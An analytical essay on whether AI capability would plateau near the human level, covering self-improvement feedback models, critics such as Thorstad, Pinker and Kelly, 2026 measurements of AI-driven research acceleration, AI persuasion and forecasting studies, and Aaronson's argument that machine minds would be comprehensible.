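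Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then fade, which they call a growth spurt. AI may be good at improving only some parts of its own software, especially those where changes can be tested quickly. Suppose the software has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them vastly more efficient. The whole can become at most twice as efficient until somebody improves the other part. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can gain at most another factor of two by using the rest.

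The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become superhuman at optimising algorithms while improving much more slowly at work where success is hard to check. This would fit the uneven way AI learns from rewards, and it could leave a system near the human level in research judgement after it had far surpassed people in programming.

### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that self-improvement will carry machine intelligence orders of magnitude beyond people. He first argues that anyone who predicts very fast growth through many doublings is making an extraordinary claim and bears the burden of proof. Fast growth in the past, he says, is not enough to meet that burden. In 1960, a model of world population growth implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed.

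Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, since it comes from the supply of ideas and not from the people looking for them.

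Thorstad is right about that, but r already takes it into account. At an r of 1.4, each doubling takes 64 percent more work than the last, and progress still accelerates because the research workforce grows faster than the work. His semiconductor example fits his argument poorly. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, so r was about 5. If better chips had automatically supplied proportionally more chip researchers, that r would have been far more than enough for runaway growth. Thorstad can reply that Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistor counts, has since reached its limits or is about to, so the high r did not last. That is a good reason to expect any acceleration to end, but we can't infer from it how far from the human level the end would be.

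Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and one tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Factories, energy and raw materials also take time to obtain. These are stronger objections to rapid growth in hardware than to a loop that needs only better software, though computing power for experiments may still limit that loop. Making AI research ten times faster would be a very large change, even if it got no faster after that.

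Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess ratings, Go ratings, weather prediction and several other measures. The strength of this evidence depends on the scale. On the usual chess scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad still has a point when he asks what it would mean for a machine to be a thousand times more intelligent. A model that counts research output does not answer that question, so it cannot show that such a machine would result.

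Thorstad finds the positive arguments no better. Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom expects rapid growth when a lot of design effort meets little resistance, and lists ways resistance might be low, such as giving a system far more text to learn from. Thorstad accepts that several of these would produce quick improvements, but sees no reason to think the improvements would continue.

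All this makes it unreasonable to be confident of a long explosion. It gives much less support to the idea that progress would stall near the human level, and Thorstad does not claim otherwise. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Building a system moderately better than the best people would require going no further than that.

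### A ceiling at the researchers' own level

One argument does apply specifically to the human level. Researchers may find a machine progressively harder to improve as it approaches their own intelligence. If so, human researchers would slow down near the human level, even if nothing about intelligence itself made that level special. Researchers of another species would slow down near their own level instead.

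Researchers' ability can limit the system they build when they must judge its work by their own understanding, since they can't reward merits they can't see. But AI researchers usually improve the learning method, as AlphaZero's makers did, rather than write the system's thoughts themselves. Where a program can check the results, the researchers' ability limits the system only indirectly.

The argument also depends on the research workforce staying the same. Once an AI system matches human researchers, a very large number of copies can join them. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon many millions. The first human-level systems might need thousands of seconds of machine thinking to match one second of human thought, so ten million copies would be equivalent to a few thousand people. Greater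 efficiency would then increase that number. Research effort would therefore rise sharply at the point where the difficulty was supposed to peak.

Progress would stall for good only if the difficulty outpaced even this effort, so that the gains shrank as quickly as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. That could happen, but the only reason anyone has given for the gains to start shrinking so steeply at the level of the first researchers is that it is hard to judge work one cannot follow.

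### What the laboratories measured in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI system, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. The share had been under 1 percent in February, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous in August, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*).

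Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and documents. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to measure its own automation. The share of work automated is also not a direct measure of how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

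METR, an independent organisation that studies AI capabilities and risks, spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which people were using mainly as an assistant, and saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

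Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes serious limits in the report. Anthropic could remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR's broader estimate is an acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, and its estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration is very uncertain.

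Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate of their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15 percent per index point, productivity doubles in five points. If the polls were accurate and the newer model scored no more than five points above Mythos 5, the loop would now meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

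But progress became about twice as fast, not 12 times. Employees may overestimate their gains, and human labour is only one input to research. The doubling also doesn't show that r exceeds 1. Even if r is 0.7, progress would speed up while more of the work was being handed to AI, then slow again afterwards. Showing that r exceeds 1 would require seeing the pace keep rising after staff, computing power and the share of automated work had stopped growing.

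OpenAI has released less information about speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite its July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming had grown a hundredfold in six months. This figure measures how much the AI is used, not what it achieves. The Indian Express notes that the company also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

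None of this looks like a stall, but the evidence covers about a year at one company, with systems that still depend on human researchers.

### Stopping by choice

AI could also stay near the human level because people decide to keep it there. Chalmers thought this was the most likely way for the process to stop. Such a halt would not be evidence that intelligence is hard to increase. It would not change the value of r, and progress could resume whenever people changed their decision.

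In 2026, after several hacking incidents involving autonomous AI systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in developing the most advanced models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Public resistance can slow development even without an agreement to do so. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of the year.

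AI progress could be deliberately slowed without being stopped. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could commit not to let AI accelerate software progress beyond some threshold, such as five times the recent pace, without specific safeguards. They also imagine governments imposing restrictions when progress seems too fast and lifting them when it seems too slow, much as many governments adjusted restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Progress could then stay roughly exponential for a long time, which would otherwise require r to be almost exactly 1.

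Limiting the supply of chips would not be enough to hold AI at the human level. With an r of 0.7, AI could still progress at roughly today's rate for about a year if hardware stopped improving on the day AI could do all of its own research. People would have to restrict the research itself, including research that AI systems do on existing computers.

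## How much room lies above human performance

Improvement could also stall near the human level because there is little left to improve. The headroom of a task is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, since any careful adult can play it perfectly. If most important work were like that, even the fastest research loop would produce systems only slightly better than the best people.

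### Whether "superintelligence" names anything real

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that there is any such thing as superintelligence and expects "just better and better gadgets" instead. He and Scott Aaronson debated this on Aaronson's blog, starting with *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A strategy that is clever under one set of rules can be stupid under another, so he thinks there are as many intelligences as goals and environments.

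Aaronson answered by imagining an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. It could be a neuron-by-neuron emulation of Einstein's brain, which is possible in principle if Chalmers is right that the brain is a machine. If we added sped-up versions of other great minds, with thousands of copies of each, people would have little intellectual work left beyond understanding and carrying out the machines' ideas.

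Pinker replied that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would hardly help. Aaronson pointed out that the simulated Einstein has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that search as well as the extra speed. He seems to be right, but his example establishes only a speed advantage, and it doesn't answer Pinker's other reply that particle accelerators and clinical trials would not run any faster.

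Their second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, addressed the question of quality more directly. The writer Sarah Constantin had noted that Pinker himself defends the general factor of intelligence, a statistical measure based on the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. She asked why this measure should stop making sense above the human maximum. Pinker compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines tend to have better suspension too, he argued, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could build a supercar by extrapolating it.

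Pinker also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone could list these powers and would recognise Superman if they met him. Machines can already fly and see X-rays, but they use a different technology for each, and no single physiology called "superpower" underlies all these abilities. Superintelligence, he wrote, likewise "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world".

Aaronson replied that a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have said the same about computers, asking why one device would play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. He thought people would recognise a being as superintelligent if it surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person, and he saw no reason why physics should rule this out. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and the scarcity of energy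 all limited the size of the human brain. Evolution also did not select for an understanding of algebraic number theory. It would be surprising if a brain that developed under these constraints were anywhere near the physical limit.

This is a good reason to think that better minds than ours are possible. But we can't infer from it how much better they would perform on any particular task, because the task itself may limit performance. Pinker's remaining argument is that something can be possible but not worth building. People in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are physically possible, but nobody makes them because they would be very difficult to build and of doubtful benefit. The same reasons could keep people from ever building a superintelligence, but they would not mean that human intelligence is the upper limit.

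### Kelly's objections

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a longer case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is uneven. He adds that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

But such trade-offs apply when the amount of material and energy is fixed, and a data centre has far more of both than a brain. It could outperform a person at many things and still be worse at each than a specialised machine of the same size. A general system can also use specialised ones, as people use calculators.

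Kelly next objects that intelligence must have a limit, since every other physical quantity seems to have one, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" There probably is a maximum, but it could be far above us. Speed has a limit too, and light travels more than 20 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. Kelly gives no reason to think that people are near the limit of intelligence, and Aaronson's points about the brain suggest they are not.

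He also expects machines made of silicon to think differently from people, because imitating a brain on very different hardware would be too slow or too expensive. That would make AI strange, but it does not limit how well it could perform.

His best objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent would still need a collider, and nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking. That takes experiments, which can't go faster than the cells grow. Simulations always leave something out, so they can't replace all of these experiments.

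Waiting for experimental results slows biology and physics much more than mathematics or programming. Even in biology, a better scientist might choose better experiments and learn more from each, so an AI could still be much better than human scientists despite the wait. Kelly himself expects AI to speed up discovery significantly.

### Problems that stay hard for faster machines

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra ability seems to help very little. Suppose a planner must find the best combination of yes-or-no decisions by checking every combination. Each additional decision doubles the number of combinations. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about ten more decisions in the same time (2¹⁰ is 1,024), and one a million times faster only about twenty more.

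The technologist Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to self-improvement. In a passage that the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Branwen objects that the AI could copy itself to produce a successor just as intelligent as itself.

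Naam's figure doesn't follow from his assumption either. If a team with a research capacity of 1 built an AI with a capacity of 2, that AI could do twice as much work in the same time, which would make its successor √2 times as intelligent, with a capacity of 2.83. The next ones would have capacities of 3.36 and 3.67. On Naam's assumption, the gains would keep shrinking and capacity would level off at four times that of the original team.

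Branwen considers every premise of the general argument questionable or false. The argument is that most tasks that need intelligence are hard problems, which anyone can solve only when they are small, so the best problem-solver can handle only slightly larger problems than the others. The rewards would then be only slightly greater and would make little difference in the long run.

The proofs of difficulty usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which people seldom need. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. But researchers have exactly solved cases with up to 85,900 cities, and for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities they found a route within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible.

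No future intelligence could shorten that world tour by even a twentieth of a percent. When people can already get that close to the best possible result with ordinary software, greater intelligence adds almost nothing.

However, a small advantage can matter a lot when people compete. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. If we ignore draws, the usual formula for chess ratings implies that Komodo would win 94 percent of single games against Carlsen and 99.8 percent of five-game matches. A company that made slightly better decisions than its rivals every day could similarly end up far ahead of them.

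Brains show that diminishing returns can coexist with very large effects. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, but Branwen remarks that cats aren't as good at catching mice as one might expect. People have about 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Each additional neuron probably contributed less than the one before, but humans still came to control most of the planet.

A more basic weakness of the hardness argument is that it applies equally to people and machines. It shows that neither can do everything, but not that people already do nearly as well as possible. Go, for example, is hard in the technical sense, and machines now play it far better than any person.

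### Systems that magnify small errors

In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors in the initial measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors double every two days, instruments a thousand times as accurate keep the forecast useful for about twenty more days, because the error takes about ten doublings to grow back to its old size. Another twenty days would require instruments a thousand times as accurate again. In general, making the measurements m times as accurate adds 2 × log₂(m) days.

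Intelligence may help forecasters decide what to measure and build better models, but it can't recover information that nobody collected. Sotala thinks similar limits apply to predicting human societies, so even a superhuman system might have only a limited advantage there. He also points out that the existence of limits doesn't show that people are close to them, and concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

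Chaos also limits planning less than it limits prediction. A sailor can hold a course by noticing and correcting each deviation, without forecasting every wave. Branwen quotes a saying attributed to von Neumann, that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. That was too optimistic, but a system that reacted quickly could get much of what it wanted without predicting far ahead. It could not, however, rely on events to follow a detailed twenty-year plan.

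### How long machines took to cross the human range

Like Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that the difference between an average person and a genius is small compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. The blog Slate Star Codex illustrates the possible result with a hypothetical AI that reaches the level of a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

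Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, reports in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating the world champion, and backgammon programs took about two. In 1997, the best Go program beat an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. No program beat a professional without a head start until autumn 2015, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

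Grace explains in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) why AI need not cross the range of human ability quickly, even though human brains are similar. In a yard full of nearly identical rocket cars, some might barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one might take an afternoon because the design work is already done, but an inventor whose first car barely moves might need two centuries to make it as fast as the working ones. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in ability among people, less able people are like the broken cars, and their similarity to geniuses doesn't show that a genius is easy to design.

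So a system could keep improving and still spend decades within the human range, because the range is wide. Chess programs also kept improving after they passed the best humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* measures this with handicaps. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, starting the computer a pawn down would have put people back ahead. The handicap needed is now about 2.4 pawns. The best human players were therefore at least that far from perfect play, which almost nobody could have known from watching people play each other.

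Language models have crossed the human range faster. On the rough scale that Astral Codex Ten uses, GPT-4, released in 2023, was about as good at forecasting as an average person. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were about level with skilled forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes how its author, a forecaster, had thought a year earlier that language models were poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge, but dropped that view once they could solve important open problems in mathematics. These crossings took a few years at most, although they are not strictly comparable with chess, where Grace starts counting from beginners.

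Test scores are a poor guide to what happens after AI reaches the human level. Suppose an examination has 50 problems, and the best AI system solves 2 of them one year, 30 the next and all 50 the year after. Its score then can't rise however much it improves, so the plateau on a graph of its scores comes entirely from the examination. A perfect score also doesn't show how far the system has passed people, since the examiners usually had to know the answers. We can see how much room lies above human performance only on scales without a top, such as handicaps in chess, or on problems that nobody has solved.

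### A sceptical forecast about persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made two testable predictions about AI's limits. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

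Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, AI moved opinions by about 13 points.

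| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same two experiments.

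The AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

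This looks like a stall in quality combined with a large speed advantage. Message for message, the AI was about as persuasive as the best debaters, and it won because it could say much more. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

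These results refute the idea that skilled people are already about as persuasive in a short text conversation as anything could be. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interest. Changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your interest, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is at most a very small sacrifice, which the donor may be glad to have made. The human persuaders also worked alone and without automated help during the conversations. Testing the prediction properly would mean trying to talk people into something harmful, such as handing over their savings, which no ethics committee would allow.

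### The forecast about forecasting

The evidence on forecasting comes closer to the actual prediction. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of many kinds of events. The best AI entrant came 25th in June 2025 and eighth of 549 in the next contest, according to a news article quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs the contest, said that professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027.

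An AI system won the cup on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its own set of questions, meaning that their results were statistically indistinguishable.

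A tournament is a weak test of who forecasts best. The 2025 contest had only 60 questions, which leaves a lot to luck, and most of its entrants were amateurs. Luck is a less likely explanation for three AI systems finishing in the top five than for a single winner, although systems built on similar language models may make the same lucky guesses. *Tetlock Among the Machines* calls the tournament successes "more like exhibition results", even though its author works with an AI forecasting company.

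In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions settled so far are mostly short-term questions and questions answered from regularly updated datasets. Good Judgment provides forecasts to clients, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point is fair. AI may also be weaker at conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts thought AI was still worse at these than the top superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records.

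Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore narrowly survives. To refute it, AI would have to clearly beat trained forecasters on geopolitical questions, preferably a team with simple tools. So far it has beaten a mixed field in a contest on many subjects and matched skilled people on a benchmark. The prediction would already be false if it meant that AI would stay well behind trained forecasters. Giving the human team the AI forecasters as tools would not save the prediction, because the team could then match AI just by copying its answers. Branwen notes that in chess, human partners had stopped adding anything to the machines' play by 2018.

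If AI predicts about as well as people do, either people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict and AI will level off near them, or AI is passing the human level as it improves. Daniel Reeves argues that people are close to the limit. In 2010, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent for sports and 6 percent for films' box office takings.

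Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues deliberately make their games hard to predict, for example by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities, support this. In the sports data, the markets improved on always answering "50 percent" by 0.04. On Metaculus, where the questions are mostly geopolitical, professional forecasters improved on the baseline by 0.13. There was clearly more to predict in geopolitics than in sport, and there may be more than these forecasters captured.

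The same post tries to estimate how much. Suppose a prediction market gives a 50 percent chance to something that later happens. If AI eventually improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would give that event a 54 percent chance on average. If it improves on them by as much as the best forecasting team improves on ordinary superforecasters, it would give 56 percent. If people are as far from perfect forecasting as they were from perfect chess, it would give 62 percent. These figures are rough, and some of the inputs are guesses. The author puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the top human forecasters at about 70 percent. But even under his most generous estimate, a perfect forecaster would be quite unsure of what will happen.

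## Aaronson's argument that machine minds would be comprehensible

Aaronson's 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far* responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that by about 2045 people would upload their brains to computers and escape death. Aaronson thought this was compatible with the laws of physics but probably a very long way off. The one idea he had "real trouble with" was that future machine minds would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs. Many people expect this of AI far above the human level, and they usually argue by extrapolation. Aaronson rejected their inference that, because a mouse can't follow a dog's thoughts and a dog can't follow a person's, a person couldn't follow the thoughts of a mind as far above people as people are above dogs.

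### The ceiling in computation

His reason comes from the theory of computation, which studies what different kinds of machine can calculate. A finite automaton is one of the weakest kinds. It reads a string of symbols one at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. A table of rules determines its next state from its present state and the symbol it is reading.

A finite automaton with 100 states can't reliably check whether a string has as many b's as a's. As it reads 100 a's, there are 101 moments, counting the start, but only 100 states, so it must be in the same state at two of those moments, say after 40 a's and after 73. From then on it can't distinguish the two cases. If 40 b's follow, it will give the same answer in both, although only the first string has as many b's as a's. An automaton with a million states fails in the same way on longer strings,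 and running it faster makes no difference.

A Turing machine also has a fixed table of rules, but it can write symbols on an unlimited tape and return to them later. It can check the same string by repeatedly crossing out one a and one b until one letter runs out. If none of the other letter is left, the numbers were equal. The same few rules work for strings of any length.

Nobody has found a kind of machine that is as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. Adding tapes to a Turing machine doesn't enlarge the set of problems it can solve, and neither does replacing it with a modern programming language. Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine could read a description of any other Turing machine and carry out its steps. Given enough time and memory, such a universal machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can. As Aaronson puts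 it, there is "a ceiling to computational expressive power". Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower.

He suggests that minds are similar. People who thought ten thousand times faster than we do would be very impressive, but we could still understand their history by playing it "in extreme slow motion". In a comment below the post, he accepted that future beings might operate a million times faster than he did, but he still found it hard to put them in a different class of observer from himself because of the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure made up of definite steps. Nobody can strictly prove it, because "procedure" is an informal term, but it has stood for ninety years without an accepted exception.

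### From machines to people

The theory of computation is about machines, so it takes further premises to reach a conclusion about people. Aaronson doesn't list them, but the full argument seems to need four:

1. Whatever a machine mind does is a computation that a Turing machine could carry out.
2. A universal machine can simulate any such computation, given enough time and memory.
3. A person with enough paper is a universal machine.
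4. A person who could simulate a mind in this way could also come to understand it.

Computer scientists have proved the second premise, and nearly all of them accept the first. The first would be false if an AI used physical processes that no Turing machine could reproduce. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that human brains already use such processes. If he were right, people would have an ability that ordinary computers lack, and they could still follow an ordinary computer's steps.

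The paper in the third premise is essential. A brain has a limited number of possible states, so strictly speaking it is an enormous finite automaton, as is every computer anyone has built. Either one is universal only if it can use as much external storage as the task requires. We have good reason to think people can do this, because Turing designed his machine by analysing how a human clerk calculates on paper. The clerk looks at a symbol, remembers which stage the work has reached, writes something down and moves on.

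The rules can also be so simple that any patient adult could apply them. In a system called rule 110, for example, a row of 0s and 1s determines the next row. Each cell becomes 1 unless it and its two neighbours form 111, 100 or 000. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that this rule can carry out any computation, given the right starting row.

This makes it easy to accept that people are universal machines, but it also casts doubt on the fourth premise. If applying rule 110 is enough to simulate any mind, then simulating a mind requires almost no understanding of it, and no theorem about computation shows that whoever can simulate a mind can also understand it.

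When a reader, Anna Salamon, asked Aaronson how strong he considered the analogy between levels of intelligence and levels of computing power, he answered, "Not all that strong", though perhaps stronger than she had suggested. Even a weak analogy is enough to answer the extrapolation from mice and dogs, because it gives a clear case of a series of increasingly powerful things that ends. The existence of several steps below us therefore doesn't show that there is another one above. But showing that people have reached the top requires all four premises.

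### The conjecture about slowing a machine down

Around 2012, Aaronson restated the idea more precisely. His "strong guess" was that an AI could not improve itself to the point where it was as incomprehensibly far beyond people as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. He conjectured that for every AI that can exist in the physical world, there is some number k such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI perfectly well if it were slowed down by a factor of k. He added that k might be something like 10²⁰.

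The conjecture is only that machine minds are comprehensible in principle. It allows a different k for every AI, so it doesn't rule out k growing without limit as AI improves, or machines that nobody will ever have time to understand. At a k of 10²⁰, a person would need about three trillion years to follow one second of machine thinking.

If "understand" just meant "carry out the same steps", the conjecture would be almost trivially true. Every physical machine performs a finite number of operations per second and has finite memory. A person with paper can perform the same operations more slowly, so k would be roughly the ratio between the two speeds, plus an allowance for the time the person spends looking up what they have written down.

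For a quantum computer, this ratio could be far larger than 10²⁰. The obvious way to simulate 300 error-free qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, is to track 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Other methods need much less paper, but all the known general ones take an astronomically long time. Even so, k would be finite.

The conjecture is interesting because it says people could understand the AI perfectly well, not merely imitate it. It applies to every possible AI, however superhuman, so it applies all the more to human-level AI. A system that thinks about as well as a capable person would mostly reach its conclusions by steps such a person could have taken. People could then follow its reasons without working through the billions of operations behind them, and k might be little more than the machine's speed advantage.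 Its inner workings might still be very unlike a person's, and understanding them could require a much larger k than understanding its arguments.

### Deutsch's stronger claim and Hanson's agreement

Aaronson mentioned that the physicist David Deutsch argues for a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. In his view, no other kind of mind could have explanations that people were unable to understand. Other minds could be faster than ours or have more memory, but he thinks people can make up for both with technology.

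Aaronson's argument starts from simulation and lacks a premise linking simulation to understanding. Deutsch's claim is directly about understanding and, if true, supplies that premise.

Deutsch supports it partly with other examples of what he calls a jump to universality, where a small improvement turns a limited system into an unlimited one. A tally system needs more marks for larger numbers, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can represent any number. These examples make it plausible that explanation has a threshold too, but they don't show that it does or that people have crossed it.

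He also argues that calling something permanently beyond human explanation is in effect an appeal to the supernatural. This seems too quick, because someone can believe that everything in nature has an explanation but that some explanations are accessible only to minds unlike ours. A defender of Deutsch can answer that such a mind would still be carrying out a computation, which people could simulate. But that returns us to the question of whether simulating something is enough to understand it.

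The history of science offers some support, since people have been able to understand the explanations scientists have found so far. But until very recently, all of those explanations came from people, and we would expect people to understand those even if there are others they can't understand.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Aaronson on Singularity* (2008), agreed that AIs "would be comprehensible" but gave no argument for this. He disagreed with Aaronson about timing. Hanson thought that people would probably create AI within about half a century by copying whole human brains into computers, and that policymakers should already be taking this into account. An emulated brain is the easiest case for Aaronson's claim, because it would think human thoughts however fast it ran. Hanson's agreement therefore gives little support to the claim that people could understand minds designed very differently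 from human ones.

### Dogs that run fast or live forever

Vinge had already argued, in his 1993 essay on the singularity, that speed alone isn't enough. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Aaronson can agree that it wouldn't. A finite automaton can't compare the number of a's and b's in arbitrarily long strings however fast it runs, and dogs may be below the threshold that people have crossed.

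It is hard to say what puts a dog below the threshold for universal computation. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Salamon pointed out that people are universal only with pen, paper and some training. She thought that, with similar help, someone could probably condition mice or engineer microbes to apply rule 110. If so, the ability to take part in universal computation would not distinguish people from mice.

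Yudkowsky later made the same point about a dog. If it were well trained, very fast and immortal, it could simulate Mathematica, a program that can solve calculus problems. The argument might therefore prove too much, since it seems to imply that the dog could understand integral calculus. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that Aaronson meant anything with this consequence, and otherwise saw nothing wrong with the conjecture.

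Aaronson told Salamon that he doubted whether rats could do universal computation in any nontrivial sense. He wasn't even sure that anyone could teach a rat to recognise when exactly one of two things is true. In his view, people seem to differ from other animals in that one can "feed in an arbitrary program", and a human is probably the best animal to train for something as absurd as spending its life at a monitor.

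This reply is good but needs one refinement. A dog trained on rule 110 would not have to be retrained for each new program, because the program would be in the starting row of 0s and 1s. But someone else would have to write that row and read the answer from the last one. The dog would be a component in a machine that other minds designed and used. A person, by contrast, can hear a program described in words, write it down, notice a mistake in it and decide to run a different one.

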